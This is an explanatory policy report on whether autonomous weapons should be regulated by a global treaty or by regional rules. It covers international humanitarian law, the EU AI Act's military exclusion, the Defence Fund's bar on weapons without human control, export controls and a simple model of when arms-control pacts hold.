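# Regulating autonomous weapons: global treaty or regional rules

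## Autonomous weapons and the law that already governs them

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person decides whether to launch it and where to send it, but its sensors and software determine which truck, ship or soldier it strikes. The United Nations calls such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules, and the European Union left military uses out of its AI Act. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree on whether the world needs new law for these weapons and, if so, whether it should come from one global treaty or from groups of neighbouring states.

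### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses much the same definition. As the ICRC explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a human activates the weapon, and its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radar emissions or similar signals. The weapon compares the readings with a stored "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a tank, and strikes if they match. The user therefore knows what kind of thing the weapon will hit, but not which one, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a landmine fits it, with a footstep as its target profile.

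Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, criticise the usual definition for grouping together landmines, missile interceptors and the newest AI-guided drones, though they raise very different problems. Narrower definitions are worse because they can let states avoid the label. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Most governments and campaign groups have settled on the broad definition, and the United Nations expert group's wording of 2026 stays close to it. Because this definition includes weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban, the debate is then about which weapons the law should prohibit and which it should only restrict.

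Three systems now in service show the range of autonomy. The least autonomous is a small Ukrainian attack drone fitted with a guidance module called VGI-9. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works. The pilot flies the drone by video link, finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the target lock. The drone then steers itself, and it can hit a vehicle moving at 80 km/h even after jamming has cut the radio link. It is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, because a person picked the target.

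The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon carried on American warships since 1980, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at incoming missiles. It goes further in its autonomy. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Close-in guns of this type meet the definition of autonomous weapons, but they cause little controversy because they shoot mainly at missiles and aircraft, and a crew member normally watches and can stop the firing.

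The Russian V2U is at the far end of the range. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that flies around searching for a target and destroys itself when it hits one. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), another CSIS report, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" the V2U as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone or call it back, but did find a computer powerful enough to run image recognition. In combat, the drones flew through jammed areas, chose targets on their own and appeared to use visual markings to stay together.

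Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what chose the target, not on whether it has lost its radio link or has a crew watching it. Autonomous and non-autonomous weapons can use almost the same hardware. ZIR, a Ukrainian company that sells a target-recognition module about the size of a bar of soap, told CSIS that it was working towards drones that find and engage targets within a set zone without any communication.

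### What armies use now

Most of the AI in combat drones is still of the VGI-9 kind. CSIS found in 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones in all. According to the CSIS report, self-steering on the final approach raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though these figures draw on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the results. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), published in a Norwegian technology magazine in June 2026, reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch.

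Three weeks later, on 6 July, Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated, and the independent Russian news site Meduza summarised the findings in *NYT* (2026). The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. Ukrainian experts who examined the code said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks its own final target, for example a propane tank.

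This evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks. The case is also borderline under the definition, because if the station itself was the target, a person chose it and the software chose only where to hit. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. There may have been earlier ones, since Bondar had written in April that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. Ukraine is also running tests in Crimea of drones that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

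Outside this war, armed forces use autonomous weapons more cautiously. The ICRC finds that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. It worries that armed forces are loosening these limits, which no treaty on autonomous weapons requires.

### The rules that apply in war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds all sides in a war and limits how they may fight. It does not mention autonomous weapons, but its rules apply to all weapons, and in 2019 the states in the Geneva talks reaffirmed that this includes autonomous ones. Most of the debate is about three of these rules.

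Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature and remain so, while other objects become targets only temporarily. A civilian lorry carrying troops for an army is a lawful target on that trip but protected afterwards, and a similar lorry behind it may be carrying refugees. It is harder still to judge whether a person may be attacked, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or lie wounded, and civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC doubts that a target profile can capture these distinctions. A soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor, and states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk.

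Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Someone has to forecast both before the attack, and both change with time and place. Destroying a radar, for example, may bring a large advantage during an air raid and very little the next day.

The third rule, precautions in attack, requires attackers to verify the target as far as feasible, choose means that spare civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's view, this last duty means that either a user must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time, or the weapon must disable itself. The duty to choose less harmful means may require a commander to use an ordinary weapon instead of an autonomous one.

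All three rules apply to an "attack", and lawyers disagree on when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, the last moment at which a human can make the legal judgement. On this reading, a commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This strict test would rule out many uses in cities. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, and it advocates a new treaty, so its reading is an influential opinion rather than settled law.

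There is less dispute about weapons whose targeting changes through machine learning after launch. The law prohibits any weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC considers that this ban would probably cover weapons that learn in this way. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on regulation, reach the same conclusion.

Individuals can be held responsible for attacks that break these rules. Anyone who launches a weapon intending to kill civilians commits a war crime, whatever the weapon. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is also liable for the crimes of subordinates if he knew of them, or had information that should have alerted him, and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. If the operator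 acted in good faith and the software misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, there may be no crime for which the commander is liable. The state may still owe reparation for an unlawful strike.

### Checking weapons before they are used

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies before a weapon is used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to understand how it will behave in the conditions they expect, which is hard if its workings are opaque. A change that alters the weapon's function calls for a new review, and the ICRC includes cases where a learning system starts to select targets differently.

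More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not, so they have no treaty duty under Article 36, although the United States reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy. Even for the parties, the duty is weak, because each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result or even reveal that a review took place.

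### How international law is made and whom it binds

A treaty binds only the states that formally join it. Custom is unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as a legal duty. It binds every state except one that persistently objected while the rule was forming. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are both treaty law and custom, so they bind even states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Israel. The treaty and customary versions of a rule can differ in detail. When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires an attacker to presume that they are, whereas under the customary rule, as the ICRC states it, the attacker must assess whether there are sufficient indications to warrant an attack. A treaty rule can also become custom, as the ICRC considers the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons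 to have done.

A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. It needs no ratification, so states can agree on one or leave it quickly. A state that breaks it damages its own reputation but gives other states no legal claim. The declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023 is an example.

People debating autonomous weapons often treat two separate choices as one: whether rules should be global or regional, and whether they should be binding or voluntary. All four combinations exist. The ban on blinding lasers is open to all states and binds those that accept it, while the guiding principles on autonomous weapons agreed at the Geneva talks in 2019 are global but voluntary. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, a binding regional agreement, has kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean since the 1960s,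 while the Caribbean Community's 2023 declaration on autonomous weapons creates no legal duties. A government may want a global forum to produce only a declaration, or may prefer regional rules but want them to be binding. So an argument for global rules is not necessarily an argument for a treaty, and the weakness of voluntary promises is not a reason to reject regional rules, which can be binding.

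### The two United Nations forums

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two and may decline the rest. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They meet every year, hold a larger review conference about every five years, and have given the drafting work on autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts that is open to all of them. By practice they decide by consensus, so a single formal objection can block a decision. The United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, decides by vote, and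 no state has a veto. Its resolutions on disarmament are non-binding recommendations. It can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty or adopt a treaty text itself, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but the treaty then binds only the states that join.

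## How the European Union left military AI out of its AI Act

Unlike the two United Nations forums, which cannot bind a state that stays out, the European Union can bind its members on subjects that its treaties assign to it. On those subjects, the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 governments sit, pass regulations that apply directly in every member state, even one whose government voted against them. In 2024 they passed the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. It prohibits a few uses of artificial intelligence, such as social scoring, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. None of these requirements apply to an AI system that an army uses to choose targets, because Article 2(3) excludes military uses from the Act.

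### What the exclusion covers

Article 2(3) begins by excluding areas outside EU law from the Act and preserving member states' powers over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with that work.

The Act's main exclusion covers AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Placing on the market means first supplying a system in the EU, and putting into service means delivering it for first use, so the exclusion covers a system from its sale to its use in combat. It applies "with or without modification", which includes commercial software that an army buys and adapts. Arms companies, private contractors and defence ministries are all outside the Act as long as the purpose is military. Because of the word "exclusively", a system with both a military and a civilian purpose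 comes under the Act for the civilian one.

The AI Act normally covers foreign suppliers if people in the EU use the output of their systems. That rule would have covered a supplier that sold a European army target analysis from a data centre on another continent, so lawmakers excluded output used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Even without Article 2(3), the Act would not suit autonomous weapons well. It regulates AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A landmine is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but it is not an AI system under the Act's because it makes no such inference.

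In Recital 24 of the AI Act, a paragraph in the law's preamble, lawmakers gave two justifications for excluding military and defence uses. One concerns what the EU has the power to do, and the other concerns which kind of law suits the subject. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of EU laws, but recitals create no duties of their own.

### The limits of EU power over defence

The argument that the EU lacks the power to regulate military AI starts with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article does not mention defence by name, so the AI Act's recital on the exclusion also refers to the treaty's chapter on the common security and defence policy. Under that chapter, governments decide unanimously and cannot adopt ordinary legislation. Parliament has only a right to be consulted, and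 the EU's Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction. The EU also speaks at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under its foreign and security policy, though Russia disputes its right to speak there.

Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act mainly under their power to harmonise the internal market, which requires only a qualified majority of governments. That power suits rules on what companies may sell, but it is a doubtful legal basis for telling an army how much human control it must keep over a strike. An outvoted government would have had good grounds to challenge such a rule in court.

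Still, the limit is narrower than the recital suggests. In 2021 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. EU working-time rules could cover some of a soldier's peacetime service, though not actual military operations. Internal market law also already covers weapons as goods, through directives on defence procurement and the transfer of military equipment between member states. Article 4(2) does not stop the 27 governments from binding themselves by unanimous decision under the foreign and security policy, as they did in 2008 for arms exports. The treaties made it hard to include autonomous weapons in the AI Act, but they do not settle whether the EU should legislate in some other way.

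### The appeal to international law

The recital's other justification is that public international law governs the defence policies of the member states and of the EU, and is "therefore the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities.

The AI Act's recital reasons weakly that because international law already governs defence, it is the more appropriate framework for military AI. International treaties also govern civil aviation and shipping, yet the EU regulates both in detail, so the fact that one body of law applies to an activity does not show that a second would be out of place. The argument is strongest for lethal force, where international humanitarian law has detailed rules. But the lawmakers applied it to all military AI, including software that forecasts demand for spare parts, a use that the law of armed conflict barely covers.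 For national security work, such as that of intelligence services, the recital relies instead on the states' sole responsibility and on the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work.

The recital does not endorse a global treaty, though people often cite it as if it did. Public international law includes regional treaties, such as Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco, as well as global ones, such as the Geneva Conventions, so a treaty on autonomous weapons among European states would fit the recital's wording. The lawmakers considered international law a better place for rules than the AI Act, but they did not claim that existing international law is sufficient.

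### How the exclusion grew between 2021 and 2024

The Commission, the EU executive that drafts its laws, proposed a much shorter exclusion in April 2021. Its draft Act would not have applied to AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and that sentence did not include national security. The accompanying recital based this exclusion only on the EU's legal competence, excluding military uses where they fell under the common foreign and security policy. It contained no claim about the merits of international law.

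The Council, which represents the member states' governments, widened the military exclusion in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. It added defence and national security, extended the exclusion to private entities and to output from systems outside the EU, and dropped the word "exclusively", so that a system's military use would have been outside the Act whatever else the system did. The Council's text also contained the passage on lethal force that is now in recital 24. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 kept the Commission's one sentence on military purposes. On 9 December 2023 the negotiators agreed on mostly the Council's text, with "exclusively" restored. Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May. The document database European Sources Online gives the dates of the Act's passage.

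Lawmakers have made one major revision to the Act since then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and makes dozens of changes, mostly to ease compliance. It replaces two paragraphs of Article 2, on products under older safety laws and on data protection, and adds a new one, but leaves the military exclusion in paragraph 3 unchanged. It also extends the list of prohibited practices to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but adds nothing on weapons.

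### One system, three customers

To illustrate the exclusion, suppose a company trains an image-recognition model to find vehicles and people in aerial video and packages it as a finished system. The Act's duties take effect in stages, but this example concerns only whether the Act covers the system, not when each duty begins to apply.

The company first sells the system to an army, which uses it to pick out targets. The Act does not apply because the purpose is exclusively military, even though the seller is a private firm. It therefore does not require the company to assess the system's risks or the army to ensure human oversight. International law still applies, including the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to which every EU member state is a party.

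If a police force then wants to use the system to search footage from its helicopters, the Act applies, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. Who must comply depends on how the police obtained the system. If the army lends them its copy and the system does not already meet the Act's requirements, recital 24 makes the police responsible for compliance, because they are using it for a new purpose. If the company sells the system to both armies and police forces, the company must ensure compliance as the provider, although the army may still use its own copy outside the Act.

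What the Act requires of the police or the company depends on the task. Counting lorries on a motorway involves few duties. Matching faces in stored footage against a list of suspects is a high-risk use, and identifying faces live in public places for law enforcement is prohibited apart from listed exceptions, such as the search for an abduction victim. If the police use the system against foreign spies, their government may call the purpose national security, which is outside the Act whichever body does the work. The limit of this exemption is unclear because the Act does not define national security.

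Finally, when a manufacturer builds the model into a civilian drone, the Act applies again, but perhaps with few direct requirements. In a drone that counts cattle, the software is unlikely to be high-risk. Software that keeps the drone from flying into people may be a safety component, in which case it is high-risk if aviation law requires an outside body to certify the drone. However, the AI Act largely defers to older sectoral laws, including aviation law. Under the 2026 omnibus, only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in such products, and the detailed requirements have to come through the aviation rules.

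An army can buy a civilian drone and hang a grenade from it. According to recital 24, the Act does not cover a system sold for civilian purposes when someone uses it for military ones, whether or not they modify it. The manufacturer still has to comply for its civilian sales. The Act also applies when someone uses a military system for civilian purposes. The exclusion matters because engineers can assemble some autonomous weapons from commercial cameras and small computers, as Russia's have.

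### The bar on EU defence money

EU law is not entirely silent on autonomous weapons. The European Defence Fund pays groups of companies from different member states to develop military technology together, with a budget of €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027, of which about a third goes to research and two thirds to development. The regulation that created it is, according to the Article 36's *The European Defence Fund* report, the first legally binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. (Article 36 is a British campaign group that takes its name from the rule on weapons reviews.)

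Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the European Defence Fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". The Fund may still support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

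Almost every phrase narrows the bar. It applies only to money from one fund, so a member state may still buy or use the same weapon, or develop it with its own budget. It covers only lethal weapons. The regulation does not define "meaningful human control", and the test is only whether such control is possible. A drone with a mode in which an operator approves each target could arguably pass, even if the army that buys it never uses that mode. The bar is also limited to strikes against humans, so the fund could still support a weapon that attacks radars or empty vehicles. The regulation does not settle whether an attack on a tank with people inside counts as a strike against humans.

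The clause would exclude few of the weapons now in service. A Ukrainian drone with the VGI-9 module is eligible because its pilot chooses the target. A gun like the Phalanx is eligible because it shoots at missiles, and probably also because it is a defensive countermeasure. The clause would exclude a weapon like the Russian V2U, which has no link to an operator, at least if its software looks for people. The rule has some practical relevance for Ukraine, whose companies have been able to take part in the Fund since an amendment of December 2025. ZIR, the Ukrainian firm working towards drones that find their own targets, could in principle join a consortium, but it could not take EU money for a drone designed to attack people with no possibility of human control.

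Enforcement takes place before a grant is awarded. Companies assess the ethics of their own proposal, and the Commission screens that assessment with help from independent experts. If a proposal raises serious issues, the Commission can order a fuller assessment, attach conditions to the grant or reject the proposal. This is a real check because applicants have to describe their project to get funding. But the process starts from what the companies choose to report about a weapon that does not yet exist, and much of its autonomy may depend on software added later.

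Article 10(6) also excludes any product whose use, development or production is prohibited by applicable international law. The preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, adds that eligibility should follow developments in international law. A treaty that banned some autonomous weapons and bound the states concerned would therefore tighten the EU's rules for this fund without new EU legislation.

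### Whether the bar will last

The bar stayed in place through a major revision in 2026. In October Parliament and the Council completed the defence omnibus, a package to speed up arms production, part of which amends the Defence Fund. Europalov's *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian register of EU law, lists it as Regulation 2026/2382 of 21 October, published on 3 November. Their compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changes thirteen articles of the Defence Fund Regulation but leaves Article 10, which contains the bar, unchanged.

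The omnibus does make it easier to test new weapons in a war. The Fund can now pay for tests in Ukraine, retroactively from January 2025. The Commission had wanted to fund "testing on the battlefield", which the negotiators softened to testing "under realistic operational conditions". The bar still applies to anything companies test there.

Article 10(6) governs only the Defence Fund. The European Defence Industry Programme, which supports production and joint purchasing, has its own eligibility rules, as does AGILE, a scheme for rapid defence innovation for which the Council of the EU circulated a draft in 2026. Each needs its own clause to impose the same bar, like the one lawmakers wrote into a 2023 regulation on joint arms purchases. The Fund runs only until the end of 2027, and the Commission has proposed to repeal its regulation and move defence research into a new European Competitiveness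 Fund for 2028 to 2034. The bar will lapse for new projects unless lawmakers include it in the new fund's rules.

### Export rules

A European company that wants to sell an autonomous weapon abroad needs a licence from its own government. In 2008, EU governments unanimously adopted common licensing criteria in Common Position 2008/944. It requires them to refuse an export if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment in serious violations of international humanitarian law. They must also consider the risk that the goods will end up with someone else. None of the eight criteria concerns autonomy, so an autonomous drone goes through the same assessment as a rifle. Each government applies the criteria itself, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer.

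A directly binding EU regulation from 2021 covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for listed items, including some drones and sensors, and for certain unlisted ones that they know are for military use in a country under an arms embargo. National authorities issue these licences too.

Defence Fund money comes with few extra controls. The fund's regulation lets member states decide whether to export the resulting products, and the Commission monitors only the sale of the technology itself. As the Commission explained in IEU Monitoring's *Answer to a written question* (2021), companies must notify it before they transfer ownership of results to an outside country, and it will demand its money back if the transfer harms the EU's security interests. For development projects, the 2026 omnibus limits the duty to notify to transfers within three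 years of the final payment.

Controls on transfers within the EU are becoming looser. In June 2026 negotiators reached a provisional deal on a companion directive with two new mandatory general licences, which allow repeated deliveries without a fresh decision each time. One covers transfers between certified companies, and the other covers transfers within industrial partnerships. In *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026), The Good Lobby objects that governments will find it harder to trace where components for drones and autonomous systems end up. The group campaigned against the package and was predicting the effects of licences that did not yet exist. But the mechanism is plausible, because a government that no longer approves each delivery has fewer opportunities to ask about the final user.

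### What Parliament has asked for

The European Parliament has called for much more than the AI Act contains. In September 2018, it voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to urge EU governments to agree on a common position and work for a binding international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2021, it voted 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, to repeat its call for an EU strategy to prohibit them and to insist that a human must always make the decision to select a target and use lethal force.

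The tone had changed by 22 January 2026, when the European Parliament adopted *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), a resolution of more than 300 paragraphs. It is mainly a plan for catching up with Russia and learning from Ukraine on military drones. In one paragraph, Parliament asks member states to ensure that drones with autonomous capabilities comply with international law and have a human in the loop, so that people keep "meaningful human control" when such weapons kill. In another, it warns that fully autonomous drones could intensify the threat from swarms, deep strikes and targeted assassinations. The resolution does not repeat the call for a treaty banning them.

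Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament supports more autonomy. It cites Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, and says technology let the drones "autonomously identify and engage military targets". It encourages the Defence Fund to keep supporting AI for the autonomous operation and navigation of drones. It also wants brigades to include drone strike teams with "autonomous decision cycles", though this comes straight after praise for Ukraine's platoon-level command and may well refer to soldiers who decide without waiting for headquarters. These requests are compatible with keeping a human in the loop, since a drone can navigate by itself and still wait for a person to approve the strike, but Parliament does not explain where to draw the line between autonomy and human control.

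Parliament wants the Commission to create a binding EU framework for military drone operations, which goes directly against the reasoning in recital 24. The framework would cover rules of engagement, certification, airspace and ethical safeguards, and would apply to national defence planning as well as EU missions. In the same resolution, Parliament promises full respect for national sovereignty under Article 4(2), but it does not suggest which treaty power would support such a law.

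The resolution passed by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. Resolutions of this type express an opinion and are not binding under the EU treaties, whatever the size of the majority. Parliament cannot normally propose legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. Parliament can ask questions and make recommendations on foreign and defence policy, but the member governments decide. It had real power over the Defence Fund because it passes the EU's spending programmes jointly with the Council. This helps to explain why the EU has put its binding limits on autonomous weapons into rules about spending.

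### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, whose members include Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, which is also open to countries outside Europe. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from its scope. The exemption for national security activities is more limited, because a party must still conduct them in line with international law, including its human rights obligations.

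The Council of Europe's defence exclusion comes mainly from its founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of its remit, and has little to do with any view about AI. European states that wanted a regional treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have to amend that statute or negotiate elsewhere.

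## The case for one global instrument

Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act leaves lethal force to public international law without asking for new international rules, but most of the world's governments do ask for them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counts 130 countries that have expressed support for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states were in favour halfway through the review conference in November. That number is probably lower because some supporters did not attend or speak.

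The most prominent supporters are António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, they asked states to immediately start negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Guterres repeated the request at the Security Council on 24 November, three days after the review conference closed, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Spoljaric said at the same debate that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

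These supporters argue mainly against having no treaty at all and rarely compare a global treaty with a regional one. Stop Killer Robots treats regional initiatives as groundwork for a global treaty, not as an alternative to it. Anyone making the case for global rules over regional ones has to piece it together from remarks made for other purposes and fill in some of the steps.

Supporters of a global treaty also appeal to urgency. This is a good reason to make binding rules soon, but it does not favour global rules over regional ones. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper, cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons had spread. It warns that the risks of autonomous weapons "will be far harder to contain" once armies have deployed them widely. If speed is what matters, small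 groups have the advantage, because a few like-minded neighbours can usually agree faster than 128 governments that each have a veto.

### Rules that bind both sides

An army gives up a weapon more willingly if its enemy does too. Several governments came close to making this argument in September 2026, at a meeting in Geneva to prepare for the review conference. South Korea stressed the importance of "bringing all major states into the process", and Japan asked for "universal and effective norms", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript. Guterres and Spoljaric made a broader claim in 2023, that clear international red lines "will benefit all States", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*.

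People on each side are safer if the other side's weapons are limited. Shared limits could also slow the arms race. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, observe that nobody yet knows how much AI-powered weapons will matter in battle. Governments therefore tend to overestimate them and invest heavily to avoid falling behind, and each government's spending prompts its rivals to spend more. A rule that bound all the rivals, rather than only one, would let each of them hold back safely.

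Humanitarian law generally binds each side in a war regardless of what the other does. If one army bombs hospitals, its enemy must still spare them. The CCW's weapons protocols are more conditional. Under Article 7 of the convention, a state that has accepted a protocol must obey it towards other states that have accepted it, but towards an outsider only if the outsider also accepts and applies the rules. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore not stop a state bound by it from using prohibited weapons against an enemy that had not accepted it.

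This escape is less useful than it seems. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes banning the development as well as the use of weapons that target people, and an army gains little from the right to use a weapon it has never developed.

Reciprocity requires that likely enemies accept the same rule, and likely enemies are often neighbours. India and Pakistan could get much of the benefit from a bilateral treaty. The reciprocity argument therefore supports a binding rule better than a global one, because few governments will disarm in return for a promise that their enemy can abandon at any time. The argument is weakest for non-state armed groups. Guterres warned the Security Council that AI-enabled targeting is within their reach too, Xinhua reported. Humanitarian law binds such groups in civil wars, but they cannot join the treaty,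 and a group with cheap drones and few other weapons has little to gain from restraint.

### Facing outsiders without the weapon

States that give up autonomous weapons on their own may have to fight an enemy that has kept them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that policymakers "may resist unilateral regulation for fear of losing strategic advantage". According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of developing and operating the weapons stayed out. Singapore was warning against a premature treaty in the CCW and did not mention regional rules, but the same reasoning applies to them. Some European governments have acted on a similar fear. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that they had recently left the landmine treaty over threats from Russia.

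A simple illustrative model helps to test this argument. Suppose that a group of states agrees to give up a type of autonomous weapon. Each member gains g from the others' restraint, but may have to fight an outsider that has kept the weapon. If p is the chance of such a war and d is the disadvantage of fighting it without the weapon, a member's expected loss is p × d. A state benefits from joining if g is larger than p × d.

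If the gain from joining the pact is g = 2, the probability of a loss from joining is p = 0.5, and the size of that loss is d = 6, then the expected loss is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is more than the gain. A government that considers only its own security will stay out, and the pact will fail.

If every state joins, there are no outsiders left, but a member could still cheat undetected. If the chance of that is q = 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.6. The gain is still 2, so the pact holds. With these numbers it would hold for any q below two thirds, so a universal treaty could survive a good deal of cheating.

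Real treaties fall between these cases. Let s be the share of a member's war risk that comes from states outside the treaty. Outsiders certainly have the weapon, while other members have it only if they cheat, so the expected loss becomes p × d × (s + (1 − s) × q). Only s changes in the table.

| Share of war risk from outside the treaty | Expected loss | Gain minus loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
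| 100% | 3.00 | −1.00 | Pact fails |
| 80% | 2.52 | −0.52 | Pact fails |
| 50% | 1.80 | +0.20 | Pact barely holds |
| 0% | 0.60 | +1.40 | Pact holds |

The break-even point is about 58 per cent. Neither the number of members nor their location appears in the formula, so who joins matters more than geography. Each member needs the treaty to include the states it might have to fight. Poland, for example, worries mostly about Russia. A treaty with 130 members but without Russia would leave Poland almost as exposed as a pact among the 27 EU states. At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. A "global" treaty without the main military powers therefore shares the weakness of regional rules, while a pact between just two hostile neighbours could hold.

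A state with few enemies risks little by joining, even if every possible enemy stays out. If p is 0.05 instead of 0.5, its expected loss in that case is only 0.3.

The result also depends heavily on d, which depends on what the rules prohibit. The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Under its proposals, an army could keep missile interceptors, as well as drones whose pilots choose the target. If these could do most of what the prohibited weapons do, d might be 3 instead of 6. The expected loss would then be 1.5, and even a regional pact would hold. The ban on blinding lasers was probably easy to accept because armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

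The gain g may differ between regions too. EU members are very unlikely to fight one another, so they gain little security from one another's restraint. In a region where neighbours threaten each other, g would be larger. Outsiders can also reduce the exposure without joining, as the nuclear powers did when they promised not to use nuclear weapons against members of Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone.

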